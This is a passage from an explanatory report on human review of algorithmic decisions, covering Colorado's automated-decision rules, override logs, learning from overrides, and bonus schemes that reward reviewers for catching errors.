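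If the Act applies and the applicant is rejected, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide if commercially reasonable. Staney reports that under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in that review. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that a company needs specific evidence to refuse a review as commercially unreasonable.

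For at least three years after the decision, employers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). Its examples are software records, such as version identifiers and lists of changes. But an employer that wants to rebut the presumption two years later will also need a record of what its recruiter read.

It is uncertain when Colorado will enforce any of this. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the adopted rules become final 20 days after publication. But the AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court, and the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. He has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*,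 Crenshaw (2026) criticises this promise on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce because it doesn't bind the attorney general later.

### Overriding to prove independence

The last item on Colorado's list may give employers a reason to want some decisions that contradict the software on file, whether or not those decisions are right, because they would help to show that the reviewer was independent.

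Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and recruiters accept them all without looking. Their employer then tells them to override 30, and they choose which ones at random. On average they would correct about one error and reverse 29 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 30 to about 58. The log would show a 3% override rate, the same as if they had overridden only the 30 wrong recommendations.

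Such a quota might not work as a legal defence, because contradicting the tool in 30 cases doesn't show that anyone reviewed the other 970. Colorado's test concerns the tool's influence on a particular decision. But a company that has to defend its whole hiring process might still want to cite an override rate above zero, and a manager who hears that from the legal department could turn it into a target.

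In individual cases, the incentive could also work against applicants. An employer that hires someone the tool advised against has no rejection to explain to that person. If it rejects someone the tool recommended, it can cite the mismatch as evidence that the tool had no material influence, and perhaps avoid explaining the rejection. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether employers will respond in either way.

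The Colorado Department of Law had considered two sets of evidence in August, and only one included inconsistent decisions. The other covered whether the reviewer had analysed substantial independent information and whether the outcome was consistent with it. This second test is better because a recruiter who reads the interview notes and agrees with the tool can pass it. But the department had paired it with a looser definition of "de minimis", which would have treated any factor that wasn't substantial as trivial, so the Act might have covered fewer tools.

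A similar disagreement about the reviews that rejected applicants can request came up at the October hearing. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports questions about whether to focus on the review's quality and independence or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Changed outcomes are easier to count, but judging reviews by that count rewards reviewers for reversing sound decisions.

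The August draft with the inconsistent-decision item also accepted as evidence a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before she could see the output. In the benefits office, the caseworker would enter "grant" or "refuse" and a short reason, and only then see the recommendation. This would protect her first judgment from automation bias. It would also give the office a record of every case, including those where she agreed with the system from the start, and show how often the recommendation changed her mind.

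Recording an initial judgment takes time in every case and may make the reviewer cling to a mistaken view. An office could limit both problems by using this procedure for only a random sample of files.

### Do regulators object to one-sided requirements?

In its draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority comes closest to objecting to forms that require reasons only for overrides, because it expects reviewers to be able to justify acceptances too. An office that teaches its staff to defend only their overrides would fall short of that. The draft's wording still allows such a form, since being able to justify an acceptance when asked is much less work than writing a reason every time.

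An organisation that follows the ICO's advice on logging would also have some record of acceptances. But it could still ask reviewers for one click to accept a recommendation and a paragraph to override it, which would keep most of the deterrent to overriding.

Colorado's rules encourage overrides, unlike a form that requires an explanation only when the reviewer overrides. The employer needs evidence of independent review when a recruiter agrees with the tool, while a disagreement is already evidence in the employer's favour. If the employer therefore asks for notes on acceptances, agreeing could take more work than overriding. In the model, a burden of 4 for accepting and none for overriding would lower the threshold for overriding from 0.5 to 0.3, so the reviewer would start overriding recommendations that she thought were probably right.

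### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green raises a more basic objection to laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most research suggests that they can't. In his view, requiring a human reviewer then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employees who operate it.

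An override log can make that shift easier. Reviewers in Office B, from the earlier example, missed 82 of their system's errors. If one of those errors harms somebody, the agency can point out that the caseworker had the power to override it and didn't. The file records her name on the decision but doesn't mention the person who bought the system.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, rather than banning them or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, it shouldn't build the algorithm into its decisions. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

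Green's proposal would move the burden of explanation from the caseworker to the agency. Under a one-sided rule, the caseworker has to explain why she disagrees with the system, though nobody may ever have had to explain why the office should trust it. The proposal would require that explanation before she sees her first recommendation. The process would be slow, and public approval wouldn't guarantee quality if the people giving it didn't understand the evidence or had already decided they wanted the system.

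One reply to Green is that good records would make human oversight testable, so legislators would no longer have to take it on trust. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, asks for records of what human reviewers considered. Unlike a log of overrides, these records could show that a caseworker opened only the recommendation, which would let an outsider challenge the claim that she reviewed the case.

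The reply partly answers Green's objection that policymakers have relied on an untested assumption. But a record of what a reviewer read doesn't show whether reading it improved her decision. To find that out, somebody has to re-examine a sample of cases, including those where she accepted the recommendation, or plant errors and count how many she catches. If the law treats a full file as sufficient proof, organisations may buy software that fills it with plausible reasons.

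Green also wants the evidence before an agency adopts the system, when no records of its use exist. An agency could get some of this evidence from a trial on closed cases whose correct outcomes it has established. Caseworkers would review the system's recommendations for these cases, some with the planned override form and some without, and no applicant would lose a benefit if a caseworker missed an error.

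## Using override records to correct the system

A trial on closed cases can reveal some of a system's faults before an agency adopts it. Once the system is in use, its data feeds and the rules it applies keep changing, and overrides may be the first sign that something has gone wrong.

### Signs that an organisation learns from its log

An organisation can claim that it keeps an override log to improve its system but use the log only to supervise staff. To check, an outsider could start by asking who reads the log. A team leader will probably sort it by employee. An engineer would sort it by type of recommendation, to find faults in the system. If forty caseworkers each log one override that cites old tax data, the log reveals much more about the data than about any of the caseworkers.

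The outsider could also ask whether anyone checks which overrides were right. Without that check, the office can only guess whether an override reflects a fault in the system or a mistake by the reviewer.

The best evidence that an office learns from overrides is a change to the system that somebody can trace to one. An auditor could pick twenty overrides from six months ago and ask what happened to each. Many should have led to no change, since reviewers make mistakes and some cases are unusual. But if none of the twenty reached a person who could change the system, the office isn't using its log to correct the system.

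Telling reviewers what became of their notes also matters, because a reply from the engineer at least shows a caseworker that explaining the override had a purpose. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a European newsroom about taking part in decisions on AI. The staff cared whether they kept control of editorial decisions, and whether the newsroom recognised their participation as work or simply added it to their workload. Ten interviews at one employer can't show that feedback improves override notes, but they suggest that staff notice when their comments have no influence.

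### Rude comments and broken alerts

At Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, doctors and nurses who overrode an alert could type a comment. Such comments are meant for audits and don't normally reach the people who maintain the alerts. A student researcher going through overrides happened to notice that some comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts.

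The study covered comments from May 2015 to March 2017. In that time, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments each, for a total of 36,369. For each of these 120 rules, one researcher compared up to 50 randomly chosen comments with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher checked the conclusions.

Aaron and colleagues classified 62 rules as broken because each had produced at least one alert contrary to its own logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the patient's chart. Together, these 75 faulty rules made up 27% of all the rules in use. A single misfire was enough to make a rule "broken", so this figure doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong. The share of faulty rules may be higher than 27%, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

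One broken rule was supposed to warn about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. One clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The alert also appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the maintenance team corrected this, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule produced alerts recommending blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests. Correcting that rule did not significantly change the number of alerts.

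Few organisations can read 36,000 comments, so the researchers tried three ways of ranking the rules to find the faulty ones first. The first used the share of a rule's alerts that received a comment. The second used the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance. The third used a simple classifier trained on comments that a person had marked as worth investigating.

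| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| List of annoyed words | 16 | 72% |
| Trained classifier | 17 | 74% |

A random choice of 20 rules would have included about 12 faulty ones, so counting comments did not help. A crude word list did nearly as well as the classifier and took much less work. The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use the text, because the researchers had also found the faults by reading comments.

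The hospital group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with those that express annoyance highlighted. People who can fix the rules now read the kind of comments that used to sit in an audit file.

Comments can also reveal faults that have existed since a rule was written, which engineers would miss if they only watched for sudden changes in the number of alerts. But even a rule that works exactly as written can be badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a patient's medication list, but also appears when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Engineers can learn from overrides in that situation that the alert comes at the wrong moment, though its advice may be sound.

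### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Engineers can sometimes learn from overrides that have no written reasons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to slides by the researcher Imdahl, roughly three quarters of switches were to a larger box, and the resulting increase in packing time was 50%.

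Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of workers' deviations from the algorithm. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out a complicated packing plan exactly. The researchers built a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and prescribes the larger box from the start.

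Sun and colleagues tested the new algorithm for two weeks in 2018, randomly assigning orders to either the old algorithm or the new one. The test included 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Switching fell partly because a worker who already has a large box has less reason to look for a larger one, so the time saved is better evidence that the change was an improvement. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that this time is worth more than any extra cost of larger boxes and puts the possible saving at over $2.6 million a year.

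A packing log is unusually informative because the box the worker chose is itself the correction. When a caseworker changes "refuse" to "grant", an engineer can't tell from that change what was wrong. Alibaba could also accommodate its workers' choices whether or not they were right, because it only needed the package to go out quickly. By contrast, if bail judges predictably jailed people who had no telephone number, an algorithm that anticipated this would recommend jailing them too.

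### What banks must do with overridden credit ratings

Banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold must grade borrowers by risk, and employees can override the model's grade. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires a bank to record these overrides and who was responsible for them. The version in UK law at the start of 2024 also requires the bank to analyse how the overridden loans later performed, including a separate analysis for each person who made overrides.

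The rule covers overrides of the model's inputs as well as its output. This would partly close the loophole in the Polish job centres, where counsellors could change a profile by ticking a different answer. Part of the loophole would remain because some inputs are themselves judgments, such as how well a company is managed. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), all staff should apply clear criteria consistently when making those judgments.

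Suppose an analyst moves 200 companies from a grade with a 2% expected default rate to one with 6%. About 4 will default if the model was right, and about 12 if the analyst was, so the bank can count the defaults after a year to see which was closer. With only 20 companies, the count is much less informative. There is a 67% chance of no defaults if the model was right, and still a 29% chance if the analyst was. When a bank judges an individual employee on a handful of overrides, the result therefore depends mostly on luck.

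According to the guidelines quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should also improve the model where there are many overrides, and compare how well it predicts before and after them. If the overrides make the predictions significantly worse, the bank should correct how its staff use them. Banks can therefore use the same records to find problems with the model or with how employees override it, and loan performance helps them tell which.

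A loan can default whether or not staff overrode its grade, so this comparison can also reveal errors that staff missed. That gives banks an advantage over courts and benefits offices, although banks still don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. The rule may matter more as models become harder to inspect. In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) revised its guide to banks' internal models to clarify the use of machine learning.

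### Why a log of overrides is poor training data

Feeding an override log straight back into a learned system, with every override treated as a correction, is risky mainly because the log does not identify the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted. If engineers count acceptances as agreement, they train the system to repeat those mistakes. A rule that deters overrides leaves more errors out of the log. In the thousand-case example, the accurate reviewer logged 36 of the 110 errors instead of 72. The missing errors are probably those that engineers are least likely to know about already.

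Errors can also go unrecorded when the system makes no recommendation, because the reviewer has nothing to override. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults in hospital alerts often persist for long periods, and that alerts which fail to appear are particularly hard to detect.

Reviewers' acceptances may become less informative as a system improves. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that the more often AI is right, the more a company has to pay to make careful inspection worthwhile for its workers. A falling override rate after an upgrade could therefore mean fewer errors, less checking or both.

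Some logged overrides are mistakes. At the hospital where nearly 98% of overrides of kidney-related drug substitutions were inappropriate, a system trained on those overrides would have learned to withhold good advice. The recorded reasons may not help to separate good overrides from bad ones. At the two Saudi hospitals studied by Alsaidan and colleagues, users selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so for about four in five overrides, engineers had no record of what was wrong with the alert.

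Even honest overrides can call for very different responses. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts doctors' overrides of AI advice into five types.

| Source of the override | Example | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | The patient isn't taking a drug listed in the chart | The data the system receives |
| Clinical judgment | An experienced doctor finds the treatment unsuitable | The recommendation |
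| Workflow | No time to discuss it during this visit | Nothing in the recommendation |
| Local protocol | The clinic requires a specialist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| Lack of skill | The clinician has never started this treatment | Support for the clinician |

Singh and colleagues worry most about the last type. In their example, an AI system correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians override it because they aren't confident about starting the treatment. A system that learns from the majority would stop recommending the drug. They call this "suppression bias". Clinicians would then no longer see the recommendation, so none could accept it and show that it was right. Override rates would fall, making the system appear to work better than before.

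### Attempts to learn from corrections

Their remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians. Each clinician gets an estimated capability *κ* between 0 and 1 for each field of medicine, and her decisions count in proportion to

weight = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *κ*

where *β*₀ is the weight that everyone gets and *β*₁ sets how much capability adds. Treating the weights as votes shows how much depends on these numbers. If a capable clinician counts as 1 and an inexperienced one as 0.3, the 15 who accept the drug outvote the 35 who override it, by 15 to 10.5. If an inexperienced clinician counts as 0.8, the overrides win by 28 to 15 and the system still drops the drug.

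Estimating capability is harder than choosing the weights. The method rates clinicians as more capable when the system's current model predicts their decisions more accurately. A doctor who often overrides because she knows things the system doesn't could therefore get a low rating, and her corrections would count for less. The better bail judges were also hard to predict for a good reason. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular, and propose rejecting any model whose recommended treatments are associated with worse results for patients.

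That check requires care because sicker patients may get different treatment and do worse whatever the doctor decides. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, have so far published a framework but no test results. Their five types are already useful to someone reading a log, because only one of them is a reason to change the recommendation itself.

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) measured results in a more technical setting. After the vehicle data changed, it retrained a system that detects unusual behaviour in that data. The system's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed anomalies and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on the new data. It also rose from 0.64 to 0.69 on the old data, so retraining didn't erase what the system had learned before.

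But no experts took part. The researchers fed in the correct answers as if experts had supplied them, including for cases an expert might have missed. The experiment shows that this system can learn from good corrections. A log from a real office would contain fewer good corrections, along with some mistaken ones.

Other researchers want corrections to take effect without retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a method that lets a factory's quality engineers correct a misclassified item by editing the stored examples of normal products, without waiting for a machine-learning specialist. If an office used a similar method for decisions about people, a reviewer's mistake would also affect later cases immediately, so the office would want a second person to check each correction first.

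### Filling the gaps in the record

Relying on reviewers to point out errors has a drawback even when they aren't afraid to fill out the override form. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that, in many fields, people's intuition doesn't select the most useful examples for a system to learn from. The simplest remedy is to audit a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted.

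Suppose reviewers accept 1,000 recommendations a month, 80 of them wrong, and an office re-examines 100 of the 1,000 at random. It will find about 8 errors. Since each audited case represents ten accepted ones, engineers can give it ten times the weight in training, so that the errors reviewers missed count about as much as they should. One month's audit is too small to measure the error rate well, because the margin of error stretches the estimate from about 3% to 13%. After a year of audits, the range narrows to between 6.5% and 9.5%.

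The auditor can make the same mistake as the reviewer, particularly if she sees the recommendation and her colleague's decision before she looks at the file. In a blind second review, she sees neither. But the first reviewer may remember a fact from a phone call that isn't recorded anywhere, and an auditor who doesn't know it would mark a correct override as wrong. The office could ask the auditor for one verdict before she sees the first reviewer's reason and another after. If the reason changes her mind, it contains information that the system probably lacks too.

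Following up outcomes avoids relying on a second opinion, but it can take years, and some outcomes never appear. For example, a successful appeal reveals that an applicant was wrongly refused, but the error stays hidden if the applicant gives up. Companies can sometimes solve this by experiment. In an experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of the price changes employees had proposed, to compare similar products with and without the change. To limit the business risk, they only blocked changes that an algorithm predicted would do badly, so the comparison can't show whether the employees' more promising changes helped.

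An experiment like that would be hard to justify if it meant refusing benefits to people a caseworker thought were entitled to them. Public bodies can still randomise less drastic choices. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency case lists drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists. The managers presumably had information about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm lacked, and the agency could find this out without a log of overrides.

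An office can also record the reviewer's own view before it shows her the recommendation, as one of Colorado's drafts proposed for a different purpose. Suppose a caseworker gives her view first on 100 files. She disagrees with the system on 14, but overrides it on only 5 after seeing its recommendation. An ordinary log would contain only those 5. She changed her mind on the other 9, and a blind second review might show that she was right to do so in 5 and wrong in 4. Engineers would then learn of 4 system errors they would otherwise have missed. The caseworker may put less effort into her first answer if she knows that the system's answer comes next, so some of the 14 disagreements could come from haste.

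### One record for two purposes

The banking rule uses a single record both to judge employees and to improve the model, so combining the two is possible on paper. But people who fear blame write defensively. A caseworker who trusts her readers might type "tax feed is a year old again". If she expects her team leader to use the entry against her, she might instead write "all available evidence considered in line with guidance", which is safer for her but doesn't help an engineer correct the system.

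The comments at Partners HealthCare were frank. One clinician, told to prescribe a beta blocker to a patient who was probably already taking one, typed "you are stupid". Somebody who expected a manager to hold the comment against them would have been more polite, and the word list would have found less. The comment field existed for audits, so the prospect of an audit doesn't always make people cautious, though these clinicians may have assumed that nobody would read what they wrote.

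An office can keep one database and still separate the uses by limiting who sees what. Engineers could receive the case, the reason and a code in place of the caseworker's name. The code would let them notice if one person made half the overrides of a certain kind, perhaps because she had misunderstood a rule. A manager could look up the name for a stated purpose, such as an appeal or suspected fraud. The separation offers less protection in an office of six people, where everyone will guess who wrote what.

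Managers also influence what people write by how they react to disagreement. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This suggests that an office can invite disagreement without making its decisions worse. The experiment concerned decisions, so it doesn't show whether encouragement also makes written reasons more honest.

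The office still has to find out whether its caseworkers do their job well, but the override log is a poor way to judge this. Managers could instead use the blind review of randomly chosen files, which is as likely to catch a missed error as a wrongful override. At a review rate of 5%, a caseworker who handles 600 files a month would have 30 reviewed. The review might find two or three mistakes, which is too few to rank her against her colleagues, but her manager could usefully discuss each one with her.

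## Rewarding reviewers for caught errors

So far, disagreeing with the system has only burdened the caseworker. The office could instead reward her when she disagrees and is proved right, with money, a mention in her appraisal or just a note saying so. In the model, such a reward offsets the burden of explaining an override. It could also give a reviewer who trusts the system too much a reason to look for mistakes, which abolishing the explanation form wouldn't do.

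### Where the idea comes from

Many workplaces already reward reviewers for speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly instead of examining it critically.

The legal scholar Johann Laux treats bad incentives as a problem of institutional design. He argues that rules on human oversight should start from distrust of the overseers, who may lack competence or have the wrong motives, just as democracies limit the power of officials they can't be sure they can trust. His six principles are that an agency should justify its oversight with evidence that it works, rotate its auditors, let groups make some decisions, divide powers between oversight bodies, give people ways to contest decisions, and be open about how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

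Laux's six principles don't include a bonus for caught errors, and he says the effect of incentives on overseers needs more research. But the principles do suggest that in a bonus scheme, neither the reviewer, who wants the money, nor the system's vendor, who wants few recorded errors, should decide alone which overrides were right. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says the EU's law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. How an office pays its reviewers is part of that context.

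In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) calculate how large such a reward should be. In their model, a person who would do better than an AI system may still accept its answer, because working out her own takes effort. A bonus for correct answers she reaches independently removes this bias if it equals the amount that would compensate her for the effort, divided by her chance of being right. If 20p would compensate her and she is right half the time, the bonus has to be 40p.

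### Proving that an error was an error

An office can verify a caught error by waiting for later outcomes, asking experts or planting the error itself.

A bank can use later outcomes to judge whether a reviewer's override was right, because it learns whether the borrower defaulted. This method works badly for the benefits office. If the caseworker overrides a refusal and grants the benefit, the applicant has no reason to appeal, so no appeal will confirm that the caseworker was right. A bonus that arrives a year after the decision may also do little to make her more attentive when she reviews a case.

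Experts can review the file blind. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for a group to gain from pooling judgments, so a panel should have at least three. Three experts who each spend ten minutes on every one of 40 overrides need 20 hours in total. The office could have them check a random tenth of the overrides and pay ten times as much for each confirmed catch. The caseworker's expected reward stays the same, but the panel needs only two hours.

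When the office plants errors, it can tell the reviewer at once whether she was right, but it has to stop any planted refusal she misses from reaching a real applicant.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used this kind of test on the staff who check X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items. These screeners face a similar difficulty to the caseworker's, because almost every bag is harmless and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Unlike the caseworker, though, they aren't necessarily reviewing a machine's recommendation.

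In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport. Software there inserted a stored image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, into 2.9% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the system immediately told her whether the item was a projection. If it was, she examined the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives. The system recorded each projection as a hit or a miss.

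The screeners knew the airport was monitoring their hit rate. EU rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their results.

The projection hit rate is some indication of how well a screener finds real weapons. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. Screeners whose projection hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a chance of about 85% rather than 79%.

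One month of good scores is weak evidence of skill, however. Screeners needed about 100 projections each before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% if the score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 projections on average. A caseworker who handles 600 files a month would see about 17 planted errors at the airport's rate, so by this standard her office would need about a year of data before it could fairly base a bonus on her score.

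It is less clear whether the projections make screeners better at their job. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners became more skilled or got used to the images. Every screener in the data saw projections, so there was no comparison group. The projections could even do some harm, because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projected item may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

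The records also can't show the effect on false alarms. The system counted only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. Airports can measure false alarms by showing screeners complete images of prepared bags, some with a weapon and some without.

This gap matters for rewards because a screener can raise her hit rate just by pressing the button more often. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend measures that also take false alarms into account, instead of the hit rate alone. One of these is *d*′ ("d-prime"), which converts both rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

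*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

A screener who finds 80% of weapons and stops 10% of harmless bags has a *d*′ of 2.12. A colleague who finds 90% but stops 30% of harmless bags has a *d*′ of 1.81. A bonus for finding weapons would go to the colleague, although she is worse at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones.

### Experiments with payment

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, they saw an AI system's answer and its confidence in that answer, then chose either to accept the answer or to work out their own. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers.

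| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay if the participant worked it out | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

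Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright but had little effect on accuracy. The researchers report even the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as statistically significant. That significance depends on how they weighted the participants, because a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The gain of about 7 points on pictures where people tend to beat the AI is more promising, but at 0.25 standard deviations it could also be due to chance.

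False alarms did not clearly increase. With the targeted bonus, participants accepted the AI's answer less often even on pictures where the AI was usually better than they were, yet they got more of those pictures right. On pictures where people and the AI were about equally good, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.9%.

Participants offered a bonus on every picture could also collect the extra 3p without doing the work, by choosing to work out the answer and then submitting the AI's. They gave the AI's answer in 45% of the cases where they had chosen to work it out, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money.

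Paying reviewers only when the system's confidence is low reduced this, but would not solve the caseworker's problem. Her office's system may report high confidence that an applicant has hidden income because it cannot detect that the tax data are old.

Other experiments also found modest effects. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible to wheelchair users or not. Some could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. They got 80.1% right, compared with 78.2% without the bonus, and took 27% longer per picture. Clear rules helped much more, with people who had them getting 85.6% right, compared with 74.9% for those who had only a general standard. An office with vague eligibility criteria might therefore do better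 to spend its money on clarifying them than on bonuses.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change human raters' overall accuracy. Without AI help, they were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. With one kind of AI help, they were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. But unassisted raters did better with the bonus on items the AI model got wrong, which matter most for catching errors.

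*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. When money was at stake, participants asked for AI advice less often, and those who could get advice gave more correct answers. In one of the studies, they also became more willing to say they didn't know. That could be useful in an office where an unsure caseworker can pass a file to a colleague. But even with money at stake, people who could get AI advice admitted ignorance less often than people who couldn't.

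None of these experiments tested a bonus for employees who review a system's recommendations on real cases. Participants also had too little time to learn how to exploit a bonus scheme, which employees might do over several months. The experiments support trying a bonus in an office, but they don't show it would work there.

### Paying for catches without paying for false alarms

Paying reviewers for every override is the simplest scheme and also the worst. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override a system on purpose just to feel "needed", and this scheme would pay them for it. Paying only for correct overrides isn't enough either. If there is no penalty for wrong overrides, a reviewer can override everything and be paid for the ones that happen to be right.

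The thousand-case example from the model shows how a charge for false alarms changes this. Suppose the reviewer accurately judges how likely her doubts are to be right, cares only about the bonus and doesn't have to explain anything.

| Scheme | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1 per override | 1,000 | 110 | 890 | £1,000 |
| £1 per caught error | 1,000 | 110 | 890 | £110 |
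| £1 per caught error, minus £1 per false alarm | 100 | 72 | 28 | £44 |
| £1 per caught error, minus £4 per false alarm | 40 | 36 | 4 | £20 |

If a reviewer receives *r* for each caught error and loses *f* for each false alarm, she gains on average by overriding when the chance of an error is above *f* / (*r* + *f*). If both amounts are £1, this threshold is 0.5, and her bonus in pounds equals the net number of decisions she has improved. Raising the charge to £4 raises the threshold to 0.8 and deters good overrides, as a long form does. If a missed error is three times as serious as a false alarm, the office should pay £3 for a caught error and charge £1 for a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 0.25.

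Paying £1 for every correct final decision creates the same incentive, because the reviewer loses £1 whenever she changes a correct decision to a wrong one. But it costs far more. She would earn £890 for accepting everything and £934 for using her judgment, so only £44 depends on her effort. The office could pay less per decision, but that would weaken the incentive.

If the office charges caseworkers for false alarms, it would probably not let their bonuses fall below zero, because few employees would accept a deduction from their wages. A caseworker whose bonus reached zero mid-month would then lose nothing by raising more false alarms. The office could reduce this problem by deducting any remaining charges from the next month's bonus.

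A charge also can't correct an overconfident reviewer's mistaken beliefs. She might learn from a smaller bonus, but only if somebody shows her which overrides reduced it.

### Errors that are rare, recognisable or profitable

Gérard Cachon's argument about inspection implies that a more accurate system requires larger rewards. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always reveals any error. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer spends more than eight hours checking for each error she finds. If her time is worth £15 an hour, the reward has to be £125 to cover it. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the reward has to be £1,250. Planting three errors in every 100 files, on top of the one real error, would reduce the necessary reward to about £31, because she would find one error for every 25 files she checks.

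Planted errors also help show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it for a while.

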